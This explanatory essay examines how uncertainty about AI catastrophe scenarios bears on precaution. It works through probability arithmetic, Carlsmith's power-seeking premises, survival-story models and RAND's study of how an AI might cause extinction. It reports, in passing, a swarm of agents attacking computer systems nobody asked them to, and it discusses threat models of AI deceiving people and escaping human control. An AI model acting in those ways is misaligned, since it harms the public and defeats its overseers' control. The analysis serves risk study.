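# Whether uncertainty about specific AI catastrophe scenarios should weaken the case for precaution

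## What the dispute is about

Few writers on artificial intelligence (AI) claim to know what systems far more capable than today's would do to the world. Writers disagree about how this uncertainty should affect the case for precaution. Some conclude that governments should not plan around catastrophe. They argue that any particular story of how AI ruins humanity is a chain of guesses, that no such story is likely, and that a government that bases its policy on unlikely stories gives up real benefits for nothing. Others see the same uncertainty as a reason for care, because if a harm might be irreversible and its likelihood is unknown, nobody can say that it is safe to go ahead.

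In Marginal Revolution's *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), the economist Tyler Cowen took the sceptical side and recommended "radical agnosticism", the view that every specific scenario is unlikely. A 2026 Financial Times column, which also appeared in The Irish Times as *‘I told you so’ will be too late*, calls a slowdown rational because the risks are "unknown, perhaps huge, and also hard to contain". Cowen and the columnist agree that nobody can see far ahead but disagree about whether to slow down.

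By late 2026 this had become a practical question. In September Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, a leading AI company, called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) for companies to improve their models more slowly. He wrote it after a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Within a day the four biggest AI companies had endorsed a slower pace, according to Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI asked, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, for limits on how far superintelligence (AI that greatly outperforms people at nearly all mental work) may exceed human ability. President Trump, however, told Asia-Pacific leaders on 19 November that the United States opposes "any form of robust regulation", according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against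 robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry*. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, noted that there were still no new laws at the start of December, although The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* judged that Democratic victories in the midterm elections had made safety legislation more likely. Commentators disagree about whether the feared outcomes are credible. Philip Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* (2026), calls the destruction of humanity a story that the AI industry imposed, while the blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, takes the danger seriously enough to call even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate.

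### The terms

A *transformative technology* changes how a whole society lives and works, not only the trade that first adopts it. The steam engine, for example, moved work from cottages into factories and people from villages into towns. Cowen and Amodei both put AI in this category, and the dispute would be unlikely to arise over a technology that changed less.

A *scenario* is a specific sequence of events. For example, a company trains a model to find flaws in software, the model copies itself to servers abroad, and one January it shuts down a country's power grid. An *outcome class* is the set of all sequences of events that end in the same kind of outcome. Human extinction is an outcome class that includes extinction through an engineered virus, through a war that AI systems start, and by routes that nobody has thought of. Writers often use "scenario" for both. In *No, Anderson Cooper,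 AI is not going to kill all humans*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) told a worried television presenter to forget about "that particular scenario", meaning that humanity might be gone within five years. Strictly, that is an outcome class with a deadline, because it doesn't specify how everybody dies. The distinction matters because an argument that one scenario is far-fetched doesn't address the other ways the same outcome could happen.

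A *catastrophe* is harm on the scale of millions of deaths, or the collapse of vital systems, whether or not humanity recovers. The 1918 influenza pandemic was a catastrophe that killed tens of millions of people, though the world's population kept growing afterwards. An *existential catastrophe* is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A worldwide tyranny that no later generation could overthrow would be an existential catastrophe even if it killed no one.

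People who doubt that AI will end humanity may still fear other serious harms from it. Carl Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, worries less about extinction than about people using AI to oppress and kill others. A Financial Times columnist argues in The Irish Times that people don't need to fear extinction to want a slowdown, because a takeover of large parts of the internet by rogue agents "would surely be bad enough". The claim that "AI doom" is improbable is therefore unclear unless the writer specifies which outcome "doom" refers to.

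A *credence* is a person's degree of belief, stated as a probability. Franzen reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on alignment (making AI systems pursue what people intend), has a credence above 10% that AI will cause human extinction within the next decade. Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist and Nobel laureate, has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10–20%, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. People in the field call such a figure a "p(doom)". Hubinger's figure covers the next decade, but Common Dreams gives no time frame for Hinton's, so their disagreement may be larger or smaller than the numbers suggest.

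*Expected value* is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose that a factory has a 1 in 200 chance of a fire this year and that the fire would cost £4 million. The expected loss is

(1/200 × £4,000,000) + (199/200 × £0) = £20,000.

If sprinklers cut the chance of a fire to 1 in 1,000, the expected loss falls to £4,000. That is an expected saving of £16,000 a year, so sprinklers that cost £12,000 a year are worth buying, even though the owner will almost certainly see no fire this year with or without them.

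The owner can do this sum because insurers have records of thousands of factories. The economist Frank Knight, in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), kept the word *risk* for cases like this, where people know the odds, either by reasoning, as with dice, or from a long run of similar cases. One of his examples was a champagne maker who knows almost exactly what share of his bottles will burst and treats the loss as an ordinary business cost. Knight used *uncertainty* for cases with no such record. A manufacturer deciding whether to expand his factory, for example, faces a situation so nearly unique that he has no table of similar ones to consult. He makes an estimate anyway, and Knight noticed that he may also estimate how far to trust it.

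*Deep uncertainty*, a later and somewhat broader term from policy analysis, describes a state in which nobody can give a well-founded single probability, or nobody can list all the possible outcomes. A government trying in 1990 to plan for the social effects of the internet would have faced both problems. Writers on AI seldom keep to Knight's vocabulary, and they usually use "the risk from AI" to mean the chance of harm, whether or not anyone can measure it well.

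*Precaution* means acting to protect against a serious harm before there is proof that it will come. A water company takes a precaution when it closes a well after one odd reading, without waiting for laboratory results. Britain's drug regulation of the 1960s was different because it followed the thalidomide disaster; the Financial Times columnist cites it as an example of what a survivable AI disaster might set off. Precaution can be as mild as an extra test or as severe as a permanent ban, so people who say only that they favour it have not said how much they would give up for it.

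### Three separate questions

People arguing about AI catastrophe tend to mix up three questions: how probable it is, how well founded that probability estimate is, and what people should do given the answers to both.

A pair of coins shows how a probability differs from its foundation. Anna has tossed her coin 1,000 times and has seen 500 heads. Ben has just picked up a bent coin and has no idea which side it favours. Each of them puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 50%. Then each tosses ten heads in a row. If both of them began by treating every possible bias as equally likely, probability theory gives a simple formula for the new credence, Laplace's rule of succession:

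(heads so far + 1) / (tosses so far + 2).

Anna's credence moves to 511/1012, or about 50.5%, and Ben's to 11/12, or about 92%. They started from the same number, but a little evidence moved Ben's much further. When critics complain that somebody's 10% estimate of the chance of extinction has no basis, they usually mean that a little evidence could change it as easily as it changed Ben's. They need not think that the true figure is lower, just as Ben's coin might have favoured tails instead of heads.

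An untested bridge brings in the question of what to do. Suppose that a town has just built a road bridge to a new design, and a haulier wants to send a heavy lorry across. An engineer who has studied the drawings puts the chance of a collapse at 1 in 100. A collapse would cost £1 million, and the long way round costs £5,000. For £2,000 a crew can load the deck with sandbags first and measure how far it sags. Assume, for simplicity, that this test settles whether the bridge will hold. The expected costs are then:

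| What the haulier does | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Cross at once | 1% × £1,000,000 = £10,000 |
| Take the long way round | £5,000 |
| Test first, and take the long way round only if the bridge fails | £2,000 + 1% × £5,000 = £2,050 |

The bridge is 99% likely to be sound, and the haulier should still not cross it yet.

Suppose that only the basis for the estimate is different. The bridge is old, and for decades rocks falling without warning have wrecked one in every hundred lorries that cross it. The chance of disaster is still 1 in 100, but this is a risk in Knight's sense, and testing the bridge with sandbags would reveal nothing about the next rock. The test would waste £2,000, and the haulier should take the long way round. A poorly founded probability can therefore be a reason to wait, but only if waiting would teach somebody something.

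If the lorry at the new bridge were instead carrying medicine that a hospital needed within the hour, any delay, whether for the test or the detour, would do harm equal to £50,000. The haulier should then cross at once, at an expected cost of £10,000, on the same evidence that counted against crossing before. Anyone who opposes precaution about AI because delay is harmful is making the same kind of argument, which does not require a low estimate of the danger.

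Finally, suppose the engineers disagree. One puts the chance of collapse at 1 in 10,000 and another at 1 in 10, and the haulier cannot tell who is right. If the optimist is right, paying for a test leaves the haulier about £1,900 worse off than crossing without one, but if the pessimist is right, it leaves him £97,500 better off. So he may have a fairly good idea of what to do even though he doesn't know how probable a collapse is. This depends on the test being cheap, and much of the dispute over AI is about whether anything comparable to the sandbags exists and what it would cost.

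Public statements about AI can also be separated into claims about probability and claims about what to do. Duster (2026), in *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*, reports Trump's statement that "negative forces" are predicting things that will not happen, which is a claim about probability. But Trump also treats leadership in AI as a contest with China, according to Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. That is a claim about what to do, and he could still hold it even if he came to think the danger considerable. Critics who answer him with evidence that the systems are dangerous address his forecast but not his concern about China.

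Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* mainly calls for examining the actual pathways to disaster, and the assumptions and mathematics behind figures that merely look precise. Its two authors, who have spent much of their careers disputing environmental predictions of apocalypse, nonetheless accept that AI brings real risks and that governments need to deal with them. Marcus rejects predictions of extinction by 2030 but also holds that there are many real risks. Both positions are consistent, because doubt about a number, or about one outcome, does not settle what governments should do.

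The computer scientist Gao Wen, who directs a state laboratory in Shenzhen, told a forum in Hong Kong that regulators should not curb progress over any single worry, according to The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*. That comes close to a rule against regulating on the basis of any single doubtful scenario. He would, however, allow restrictions on systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals. That exception is for a kind of system, so a regulator could apply it without believing any particular story about what such a system would do.

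The bridge is a poor model in one respect, because its strength is already fixed when the lorry arrives, whereas the chance of an AI catastrophe depends partly on what people do about it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, objects for this reason to the picture of AI as a roll of the dice with "some fixed, random probability of disaster", and argues that developers and governments can make the risks very small. thezvi complains that Amodei asserts that the risks can be made very small more than he argues for it, which seems fair, but the objection to the dice picture holds either way. People who quote a figure such as a 10% chance of extinction rarely say whether it assumes that companies carry on at their present speed or slow down. A policymaker needs to know how much the chance changes between those two cases. A forecaster who puts it at 3% if the companies race and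 1% if they do not has given a government a strong reason to slow AI down, while one who puts it at 20% whatever anyone does has given it no reason to do so.

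## Whether improbable scenarios add up to an improbable catastrophe

People who doubt that AI will cause a catastrophe often argue in four steps:

1. Every scenario that ends in catastrophe needs many separate things to happen.
2. Each of those things is uncertain.
3. So every such scenario is improbable.
4. So catastrophe is improbable.

Step 3 is Cowen's claim that every specific scenario is unlikely. It is hard to deny, because nearly any detailed story about the future is unlikely, good or bad. Step 4 is about a whole class of outcomes, and it doesn't follow from step 3 unless the scenarios are few, overlap a great deal, or are each very improbable.

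### How the chances combine

Consider a story with eight steps. A company trains a model that is very good at finding flaws in software. The model has picked up a goal that its makers did not intend. It copies itself to servers abroad. Nobody notices. It earns money. It hires people to help it. It cripples the power grids of several large countries. No government restarts them before the food runs out. Suppose that each step has an 80% chance, given that all the steps before it have happened. The chance of the whole story is then 0.8⁸, or about 17%, although every step in it is likely. The rule behind this is

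P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A).

An extra step or detail can never make a story more probable, since no probability exceeds 1. If we add that the attack comes in January, and every month is equally likely, the story's probability falls to about 1.4%.

An outcome that can happen in many ways can be likely even if each way is unlikely. A woman who takes a crowded bus to work all winter is unlikely to catch a cold from any particular passenger, but she will probably catch one from somebody. The probabilities of the individual routes to an outcome only set limits on the probability that at least one of them happens. That probability is at least as high as that of the most likely route, and no higher than the sum of the probabilities of all the routes.

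Those limits can be far apart. Suppose that somebody lists 40 routes to human extinction and gives each a 0.5% chance. The total depends on how the routes relate to each other:

| How the 40 routes relate | Chance that at least one happens |
|---|---|
| No two can happen in the same future | 40 × 0.5% = 20% |
| They are independent | 1 − 0.995⁴⁰ ≈ 18% |
| All need one condition that has a 10% chance; each then has an independent 5% chance | 10% × (1 − 0.95⁴⁰) ≈ 8.7% |
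| All need one condition that has a 1% chance; each then has an independent 50% chance | about 1% |
| They all happen together or not at all | 0.5% |

In every row, each route has a 1 in 200 chance, so someone who knows only that each scenario is improbable cannot tell whether the overall danger is 0.5% or 20%.

Scenarios in the strict sense, meaning whole courses of events, belong in the top row because only one of them can happen. But forecasters seldom estimate the probability of a whole course of events. They ask whether an engineered pandemic could kill everyone, or whether a war fought by machines could, and a future bad enough to contain one may well contain the other. Adding up such estimates therefore counts some futures twice.

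The two rows with a shared condition are probably closest to the real dispute. Most scenarios of AI catastrophe require AI systems that can outwit the people trying to stop them. If the chance that such systems will exist is 10%, the scenarios that depend on them can't have a combined probability above 10%, and going from 40 scenarios to 400 would raise the total only from 8.7% to 10%. A sceptic who thinks such systems will never exist can ignore the number of scenarios. But a sceptic who expects them to exist can take little reassurance from the low probability of any single scenario, because many unlikely scenarios can together make a catastrophe likely.

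The argument can work if the probabilities are low enough. Forty independent routes to catastrophe, each with a one-in-a-million chance, have a combined probability of only 0.004%. But people call anything from a one-in-ten to a one-in-a-billion chance "improbable", so a sceptic who needs the low end of that range has to argue for it. The sceptic must also show that the 40 routes include all the ones that matter, which is difficult if, as the sceptic believes, nobody can foresee the technology's effects.

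### Two ways of breaking the question down

Some philosophers have tried to estimate the probability of catastrophe directly, by dividing the question into a few large parts. Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) gives six premises that together imply a catastrophe by 2070, and assigns a credence to each, assuming the earlier ones are true.

| Carlsmith's premise | Credence | Product so far |
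|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand their strategic position | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build such systems so that they never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some of them do seek power in unintended ways and cause enormous damage | 65% | 14% |
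| This grows until humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate from about 5% to more than 10%. Modest changes to the individual premises are enough to double the estimate. For example, assigning the first five premises 75%, 92%, 46%, 75% and 46%, and leaving the sixth unchanged, gives 10.4%.

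None of these premises describes a specific scenario, as the story of the power grids does. Carlsmith does not say how the systems take power, so his fifth premise covers every method. His 5% is therefore an estimate for a whole class of outcomes, and pointing out that one particular method is far-fetched barely affects it. The estimate also covers only part of the danger, since Carlsmith notes that AI raises many other concerns, including other ways it might cause an existential catastrophe.

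The number of premises is partly a matter of taste. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) covers nearly the same claims but divides them differently. It lists separately the claim that some AI systems will know that they are AI systems and whether they are still in training, whereas Carlsmith includes that kind of awareness in his first premise. Splitting a premise doesn't change the overall product as long as the probabilities assigned to the new premises multiply to the probability of the original.

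Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, start from the other end and ask what would have to go right. They find four ways in which humanity might survive:

- *Technical plateau*: the science proves too hard, and nobody manages to build extremely powerful AI.
- *Cultural plateau*: humanity bans the research.
- *Alignment*: extremely powerful systems exist, but their goals keep them from destroying humanity.
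- *Oversight*: some systems do have the goal of destroying humanity, but people can reliably detect and disable them.

Destruction requires all four to fail, so its probability is the product of four chances of failure, each conditional on the failures before it. If each way of surviving has a 50% chance of working, destruction has a 6.25% chance. If each has only a 20% chance of working, and so an 80% chance of failing, the figure is 41%. At 90% each it is 1 in 10,000. A person who is merely unsure, and thinks that each has somewhere between a 5% and a 25% chance, is left with anything from 32% to 81%. (Cappelen and colleagues give the bottom of that range as 24%, which looks like a slip, since 0.75⁴ is 0.32.)

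They think the 90% figures are unreasonable because each way of surviving faces its own difficulty. Huge amounts of money and talent are going into making AI more capable. A ban would need worldwide agreement, even though each country and company would have reasons to continue. Powerful systems may compete with people for resources, and people plan to control them. Oversight depends on fallible staff and equipment, and would have to work for thousands of years. They also calculate how likely success must be for the risk to be low. If the two plateaus together have at most an 80% chance, there is at least a 20% chance of extremely powerful AI, and keeping the chance of destruction to 5% or less requires at least a 75% chance that alignment or oversight succeeds. Some optimists would accept that figure, but they would then have to defend it rather than only criticize stories of doom.

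The two estimates also cover different periods. Carlsmith's stops at 2070, while the one in Cappelen and colleagues' *AI Survival Stories* covers a few thousand years. That difference can matter more than any disagreement about AI. A constant risk of 0.1% a year comes to about 5% over 50 years and about 63% over 1,000.

The estimate also depends on how the question is framed. Suppose a person who knows nothing about AI answers "50%" to every question and multiplies the answers. If he is asked about six things that must all happen for a catastrophe, he puts its chance at 1/64, or about 1.6%. If he is asked about four protections that must all fail, he puts it at 6.25%. But he could instead be asked about four things that must all go right for humanity to survive: researchers must learn how to control powerful AI, every company must use the method, nobody may deliberately turn such AI on humanity,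 and all this must last. He would then put the chance of survival at 6.25% and the chance of doom at 93.75%, without having learned anything more about AI. Someone with consistent probabilities would reach the same estimate under every framing, but only because they would not answer 50% every time. When guesses near 50% are multiplied, the result mostly reflects how many guesses there were and which outcome required all of them.

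In *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe*, the philosopher Leonard Dung proposes making one estimate by listing the ways humanity could survive and another by listing the ways it could be destroyed. Either list will probably be incomplete, so the first method tends to overestimate the danger and the second to underestimate it. As an example of a way to survive that might be overlooked, Dung describes a world with many superhuman AI systems, most of them out of human control, in which none can take over because the others would stop it. He therefore treats the estimate from ways of surviving as an upper bound on the danger and the estimate from ways of being destroyed as a lower bound. If the lower bound is higher than the upper bound, at least one of them is wrong.

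Someone who gives each of the four ways of surviving a 50% chance gets an upper bound of 6.25% on the chance of catastrophe. Carlsmith's revised figure is more than 10%, even though it covers a much shorter period, so at least one of the two must be wrong. But both bounds assume that forgetting possibilities is the sole mistake. If Carlsmith's credences are too high, their product isn't a lower bound.

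### The multiple-stage fallacy

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump about a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. He listed six stages that Trump had to pass, from an early free-for-all to a possible fight at the convention, and gave him at best an even chance at each. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of them. Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but bettors on prediction markets put the chance at about 75%.

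Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of AI, used this case in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* to attack the whole style of reasoning, arguing that people can make almost anything look improbable by dividing it into enough stages. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* describes several ways this happens. Forecasters multiply the probabilities that the stages seem to have today, instead of the probability each would have if all the earlier ones had happened. Even those who know this find it hard to adjust their estimates enough for events they are only imagining. They treat a stage as necessary when it can be bypassed, as when Trump avoided a fight at the convention by winning enough delegates. They avoid probabilities near 0% and 100%. A writer who wants a low answer is also tempted to add stages.

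The failure to update matters most. Suppose a forecaster gives each of the eight steps in the power grid story an 80% chance because he doesn't know whether defenders are slow or quick. If they are slow, every step has a 95% chance, and if they are quick, every step has a 65% chance. He thinks the two cases are equally likely. Multiplying 80% by itself eight times gives 17%, but the right answer is the average of 0.95⁸ and 0.65⁸, which is 35%. Once seven steps have happened, defenders are almost certainly slow, and he should give the eighth step a 93% chance. A shared cause therefore makes a long story more likely than it looks, although it lowered the total for the 40 routes.

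A product of correct conditional probabilities cannot be wrong, because the multiplication rule is a theorem. Yudkowsky identified mistakes that people make when they use the rule, and the remedy is to avoid those mistakes. His recommendation never to use the method, because even Silver could not make it work, seems too strong. One failed forecast, chosen because it failed, does not show how often the method fails, and Arbital concedes that a low figure for Trump in August 2015 may have been reasonable. Carlsmith's credences are conditional, and two of the six are 80% or higher. Anybody who thinks the fallacy makes his 5% too low needs to say which premise should have a higher probability.

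*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* points out that listing many routes to catastrophe can lead to the opposite error, an overestimate. Suppose 40 independent routes each have a true chance of 0.05%, for a total of 2%. A forecaster who feels that any figure below 1% would be arrogant will give each route 1% and get a total of 33%. The same reluctance to use extreme numbers leads forecasters to underestimate scenarios that require many steps.

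People also disagree about how to average over doubtful inputs. *Dissolving AI Risk* generated many artificial forecasts instead of relying on one number for each step, and reported their geometric mean, about 1.6%, as the best guess at the risk of an AI system escaping control and causing a catastrophe. The simple average and the median were both higher. A commenter objected that a geometric mean is the wrong way to combine probabilities across possible worlds, and a small example supports the objection. If the risk is equally likely to be 20% or 0.2%, the geometric mean is 2%. But about 101 out of 1,000 such situations would end badly, which is about 10%, the simple average. Low figures based on a geometric mean therefore understate the risk even if every input is right.

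### What people do with details and lists

In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1983) described to 142 students an outspoken woman named Linda, who had studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination. They then asked whether it was more probable that Linda was a bank teller or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. 85% of the students chose the second option, which cannot be more probable because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

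In another experiment, closer to the dispute about AI, Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 professional analysts at a 1982 forecasting conference. Some estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Others estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would then suspend relations. The typical estimate was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion followed by a suspension, even though the second scenario is one of the ways the first could happen. The invasion gave the analysts a reason for the suspension, which made the longer story seem more likely. Judging a combination of events more likely than one of those events alone is called the *conjunction fallacy*. Far fewer people commit it when asked how many cases out of 100 fit each description.

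Sceptics can fairly use this against vivid stories of AI catastrophe. A reader who finds the eight-step story convincing because each step explains the next probably overestimates its probability. But the analysts' low estimate for a break with no stated cause suggests that people also underestimate outcomes they have no story for. Arbital adds that readers who have heard of the conjunction fallacy may be too easily persuaded by arguments that multiply many probabilities together.

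In *Support Theory*, Tversky and Derek Koehler (1994) asked students to estimate how likely different causes of death were for Americans chosen at random. The average estimate for "natural causes" was 58%. When they asked instead about heart disease, cancer and other natural causes, the average estimates added up to 73%. For "unnatural causes" the average was 32%, but the estimates for accidents, homicide and other unnatural causes added up to 53%. People give more probability to a category once they see its parts, which Tversky and Koehler call *unpacking*.

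Someone who has heard only the phrase "AI catastrophe" may therefore give it a lower probability than he would give its parts combined, and hearing a list of forty routes to catastrophe can raise his estimate without telling him anything new. The experiment doesn't show which estimate is more accurate. More than nine in ten American deaths are natural, so the list moved the students' estimate for natural causes closer to the truth and their estimate for unnatural causes further from it. The itemised estimates also added up to 126%, so they can't all have been right.

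The conjunction experiments are a reason to trust a single detailed story less, and the unpacking experiments are a reason to worry that people given only a bare label will overlook routes they would take seriously if they saw them. Naming four ways of surviving will also make survival feel more likely, just as listing weapons will make extinction feel more likely. A forecaster can guard against this by unpacking both sides in equal detail and checking that the two totals add up to 100%.

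### RAND's attempt to describe an extinction

Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND, an American research institute known for its work on nuclear strategy, led a study in 2025 that examined the routes themselves. He describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. His team of three, sceptics by their own account, set out to test the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They left aside whether AI would try to kill everyone and asked only whether it could succeed. The collapse of society did not count. They examined three routes:

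- *Nuclear war.* The team found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with the more than 12,000 warheads that nine countries hold. People are too numerous and too scattered. The explosions would throw up less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the farmland.
- *Disease.* A germ that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could be enough to revive the species. The team judged that a combination of germs could probably come close to killing everyone it reached, but AI would still have to find and kill the communities that had isolated themselves. They could not say whether extinction was likely by this route, and they could not rule it out.
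- *Heating the planet.* Ordinary climate change would not be enough, because people could move towards the poles. A few hundred million tonnes of much stronger greenhouse gases, however, could leave nowhere habitable.

According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the report describes the route through greenhouse gases as a true extinction threat and a possible falsification of the team's hypothesis, though it adds that the part AI would play is unclear. Vermeer's summary that wiping out humanity would be very hard for AI is fair, but the study does not rule out every route.

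RAND also concluded that any such project would fail unless the AI had four things: the objective of causing extinction, control of key physical systems, the ability to persuade or deceive people for long enough, and the ability to keep going without human maintainers. These are shared conditions like those in the table of 40 routes. If the chance that some AI ever has all four were 2%, a figure that isn't from the study, then all the routes that need them would have a combined probability of at most 2%, however many there are. Vermeer does think it plausible that somebody could build an AI with all four, perhaps without meaning to, so the study doesn't support the view that the danger is negligible.

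Testing routes one at a time can also miss combinations. The Sociable quotes an example from the report, in which a disease would not need to kill more than 99% of people if nuclear strikes followed where the survivors lived. If two disasters each killed 99% of people, independently of one another, either alone would leave about 80 million people alive, but both together would leave about 800,000, the same number as RAND's germ with 99.99% lethality. A researcher who correctly concluded that neither disaster could cause extinction alone would still know little about whether the two together could.

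Breakthrough Journal makes a different objection, that RAND let its hypothetical AI secretly take over enough industry to heat the whole planet but gave it only the warheads that exist today. An AI with that much industry could presumably build more. The objection is a good one, because RAND's result for nuclear war depends on assuming a fixed stock of warheads. Breakthrough Journal also rejects extinction as the test of whether AI is safe, since the nuclear war that RAND set aside would kill hundreds of millions of people and perhaps billions. RAND's finding on nuclear weapons is only about extinction, so it isn't evidence that a catastrophe is improbable.

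The Existential Risk Observatory, an organisation that works on such dangers, argues in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* that a superintelligent system would not be limited to the three methods RAND considered. It also argues that an AI could take control without killing most people, and could then cause extinction by any means and at any speed. Its example is the Netherlands, a country of 9 million, which surrendered in 1940 after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, or about one for every 8,000 people in the country. The example shows that conquest requires far fewer deaths than extinction would, but it leaves out the army that had already invaded. Germany also lost the Netherlands within five years, whereas an existential catastrophe would require permanent control. One reader replied that the Observatory had changed the question, since RAND studied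 only methods of extinction. That defends the study, but not people who use it to dismiss existential catastrophe in general.

### Damage that builds up slowly

RAND held that extinction by these three routes is implausible unless somebody intends it. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh describes a kind of danger that doesn't require intent. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* she separates *decisive* risks, which are huge, abrupt events, from *accumulative* risks, in which AI use gradually weakens many connected systems until some trigger makes them collapse.

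Kate Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, uses banks to explain the difference. No single bank set out to cause the financial crisis of 2008. Over decades of deregulation, banks held less and less cash in reserve. For a long time this caused no failures, because a bank that ran short could borrow from another, so nobody saw a need for stricter rules. Eventually reserves fell so low that one shock could spread through the whole system.

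Such a danger can grow while every part looks as safe as before. Suppose a city's electricity supply has a 1% chance of a serious failure in a given year, and its emergency generators have a 1% chance of not working when needed. If these failures are independent, the chance of losing both is 1 in 10,000. Now suppose the operators hand both over to the same AI model, and every fault that stops one then stops the other. Each still fails 1% of the time, so testing them separately would not reveal a problem, but the chance of losing both is now 1 in 100.

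Vredenburgh uses accumulative risk to criticize Cappelen and colleagues' model of four ways to survive. They assume that if the science stalls and AI never becomes extremely powerful, humanity is safe. But AI systems no more capable than today's could make banks, power grids and governments fragile if people relied on those systems everywhere. A technical plateau would then not be enough to keep humanity safe, and multiplying the probabilities of the four failures would leave out part of the danger. She adds that accidents are less likely to provoke a ban in time, because a weakening system can absorb shocks until it reaches its tipping point.

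It is much less clear that accumulated damage would be permanent. Economies recovered from the 2008 crisis, and societies have recovered from wars and plagues that did far more harm. Anyone who counts accumulative risk as existential needs a reason to think that a society weakened in this way could not rebuild. RAND's report gives part of a reason when it warns that a population much reduced by one disaster would be more vulnerable to the next. The case for accumulative risk is stronger for catastrophes that are not existential, and regulators already have a method for investigating it. Since 2008, central banks have used stress tests to work out what a sudden shock would do to banks' capital and cash. Vredenburgh thinks that comparable tests of how far societies have come to depend on AI still need to be developed.

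## Radical agnosticism and what follows from it

Cowen's own argument goes further than the claim that every specific scenario is unlikely. In his post of March 2023 on Marginal Revolution he declines to debate the scenarios at all, and still reaches a firm recommendation, which is to "take the plunge" and build AI. He doesn't number his steps, but they run roughly as follows:

1. Nobody foresaw what the printing press or fossil fuels would do to the world, and nobody can predict the medium-term or long-term effects of a technology as radical as AI.
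2. So every specific future with AI is a distant possibility, and a future in which AI destroys humanity is only one of them.
3. Destroying is easier than creating, so destruction is easier to describe than survival. People who keep arguing about the future from a blank slate therefore grow more and more pessimistic.
4. The stability that most living Americans have known is ending anyway, so keeping things as they are is not an option.
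5. AI offers immense benefits, including help against other existential risks. If America waits, China will build it, and no international agreement could prevent that.
6. So America should take the plunge.

Cowen supports alignment work alongside continued AI development, just as he supports efforts to improve any other technology. He has funded some of this work through Emergent Ventures, his grant programme.

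### What nobody can know, and what waiting would cost

The first three steps are about knowledge, but the recommendation depends on the claims about stability, benefits and China, which concern what America would lose by holding back.

Agnosticism about AI's long-run effects is compatible with building AI and with leaving it alone, so it can't be the reason for choosing one over the other. Suppose only one country could build advanced AI, the benefits would be modest, and nothing else threatened the existing order. People would know as little about AI's long-run effects as they do now, but they would have no reason to hurry and might sensibly leave it unbuilt for a century.

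Cowen himself raises the objection that nobody would board a plane with no idea whether it could land. He replies that nobody has the option of staying on the ground. He argues that most Americans alive today have known only a world in which their country was dominant, they were fairly safe, and technology never changed life radically. In his view, AI is ending that period of slow technological change, and events in Ukraine and Taiwan may end American dominance. He concludes that a country that does nothing will lose its old stability anyway and may get nothing in return.

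If this answer means that nobody can affect when or how AI arrives, then "take the plunge" isn't advice, because there is no decision to make. If it means only that the world will change whatever people do, it is probably true, but it leaves open how fast to go and what to check first. A passenger who has to fly sooner or later can still have the engines inspected, or wait for a better plane. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* starts its argument for caution from a claim much like Cowen's, that artificial superintelligence is only a matter of time, and people who expect a dangerous machine to arrive have more reason to prepare for it.

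Cowen's claim about benefits has a different problem. He expects the good from AI to outweigh the bad considerably, which is a long-run forecast. If nobody can foresee what AI will do, he can't foresee that it will do more good than harm. He might reply that he is relying on the historical record, because anyone who could rerun history would accept the printing press again, despite the Wars of Religion and the books of Lenin and Hitler. But then he is predicting the effects of a radical technology from earlier cases, which could not include one that left nobody alive to look back on it. The record also includes harms that nobody foresaw. Fossil fuels are his own example, and the first people to burn coal in steam engines didn't expect global warming. If AI's effects are unpredictable, people should expect unforeseen harms as well as unforeseen benefits.

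Cowen's point about pessimism has some experimental support, since people give a category more probability once they have seen a list of its parts. But he attributes the bias to destruction really being easier than creation, which is a fact about the world. Suppose an engineer spends a month studying a chemical plant and each week finds more ways it could explode. She will probably be more worried by the end, and some of that extra worry will reflect what she has learned about the plant. She would be making the mistake Cowen describes only if she never looked at the safety valves.

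### The safe uncertainty fallacy

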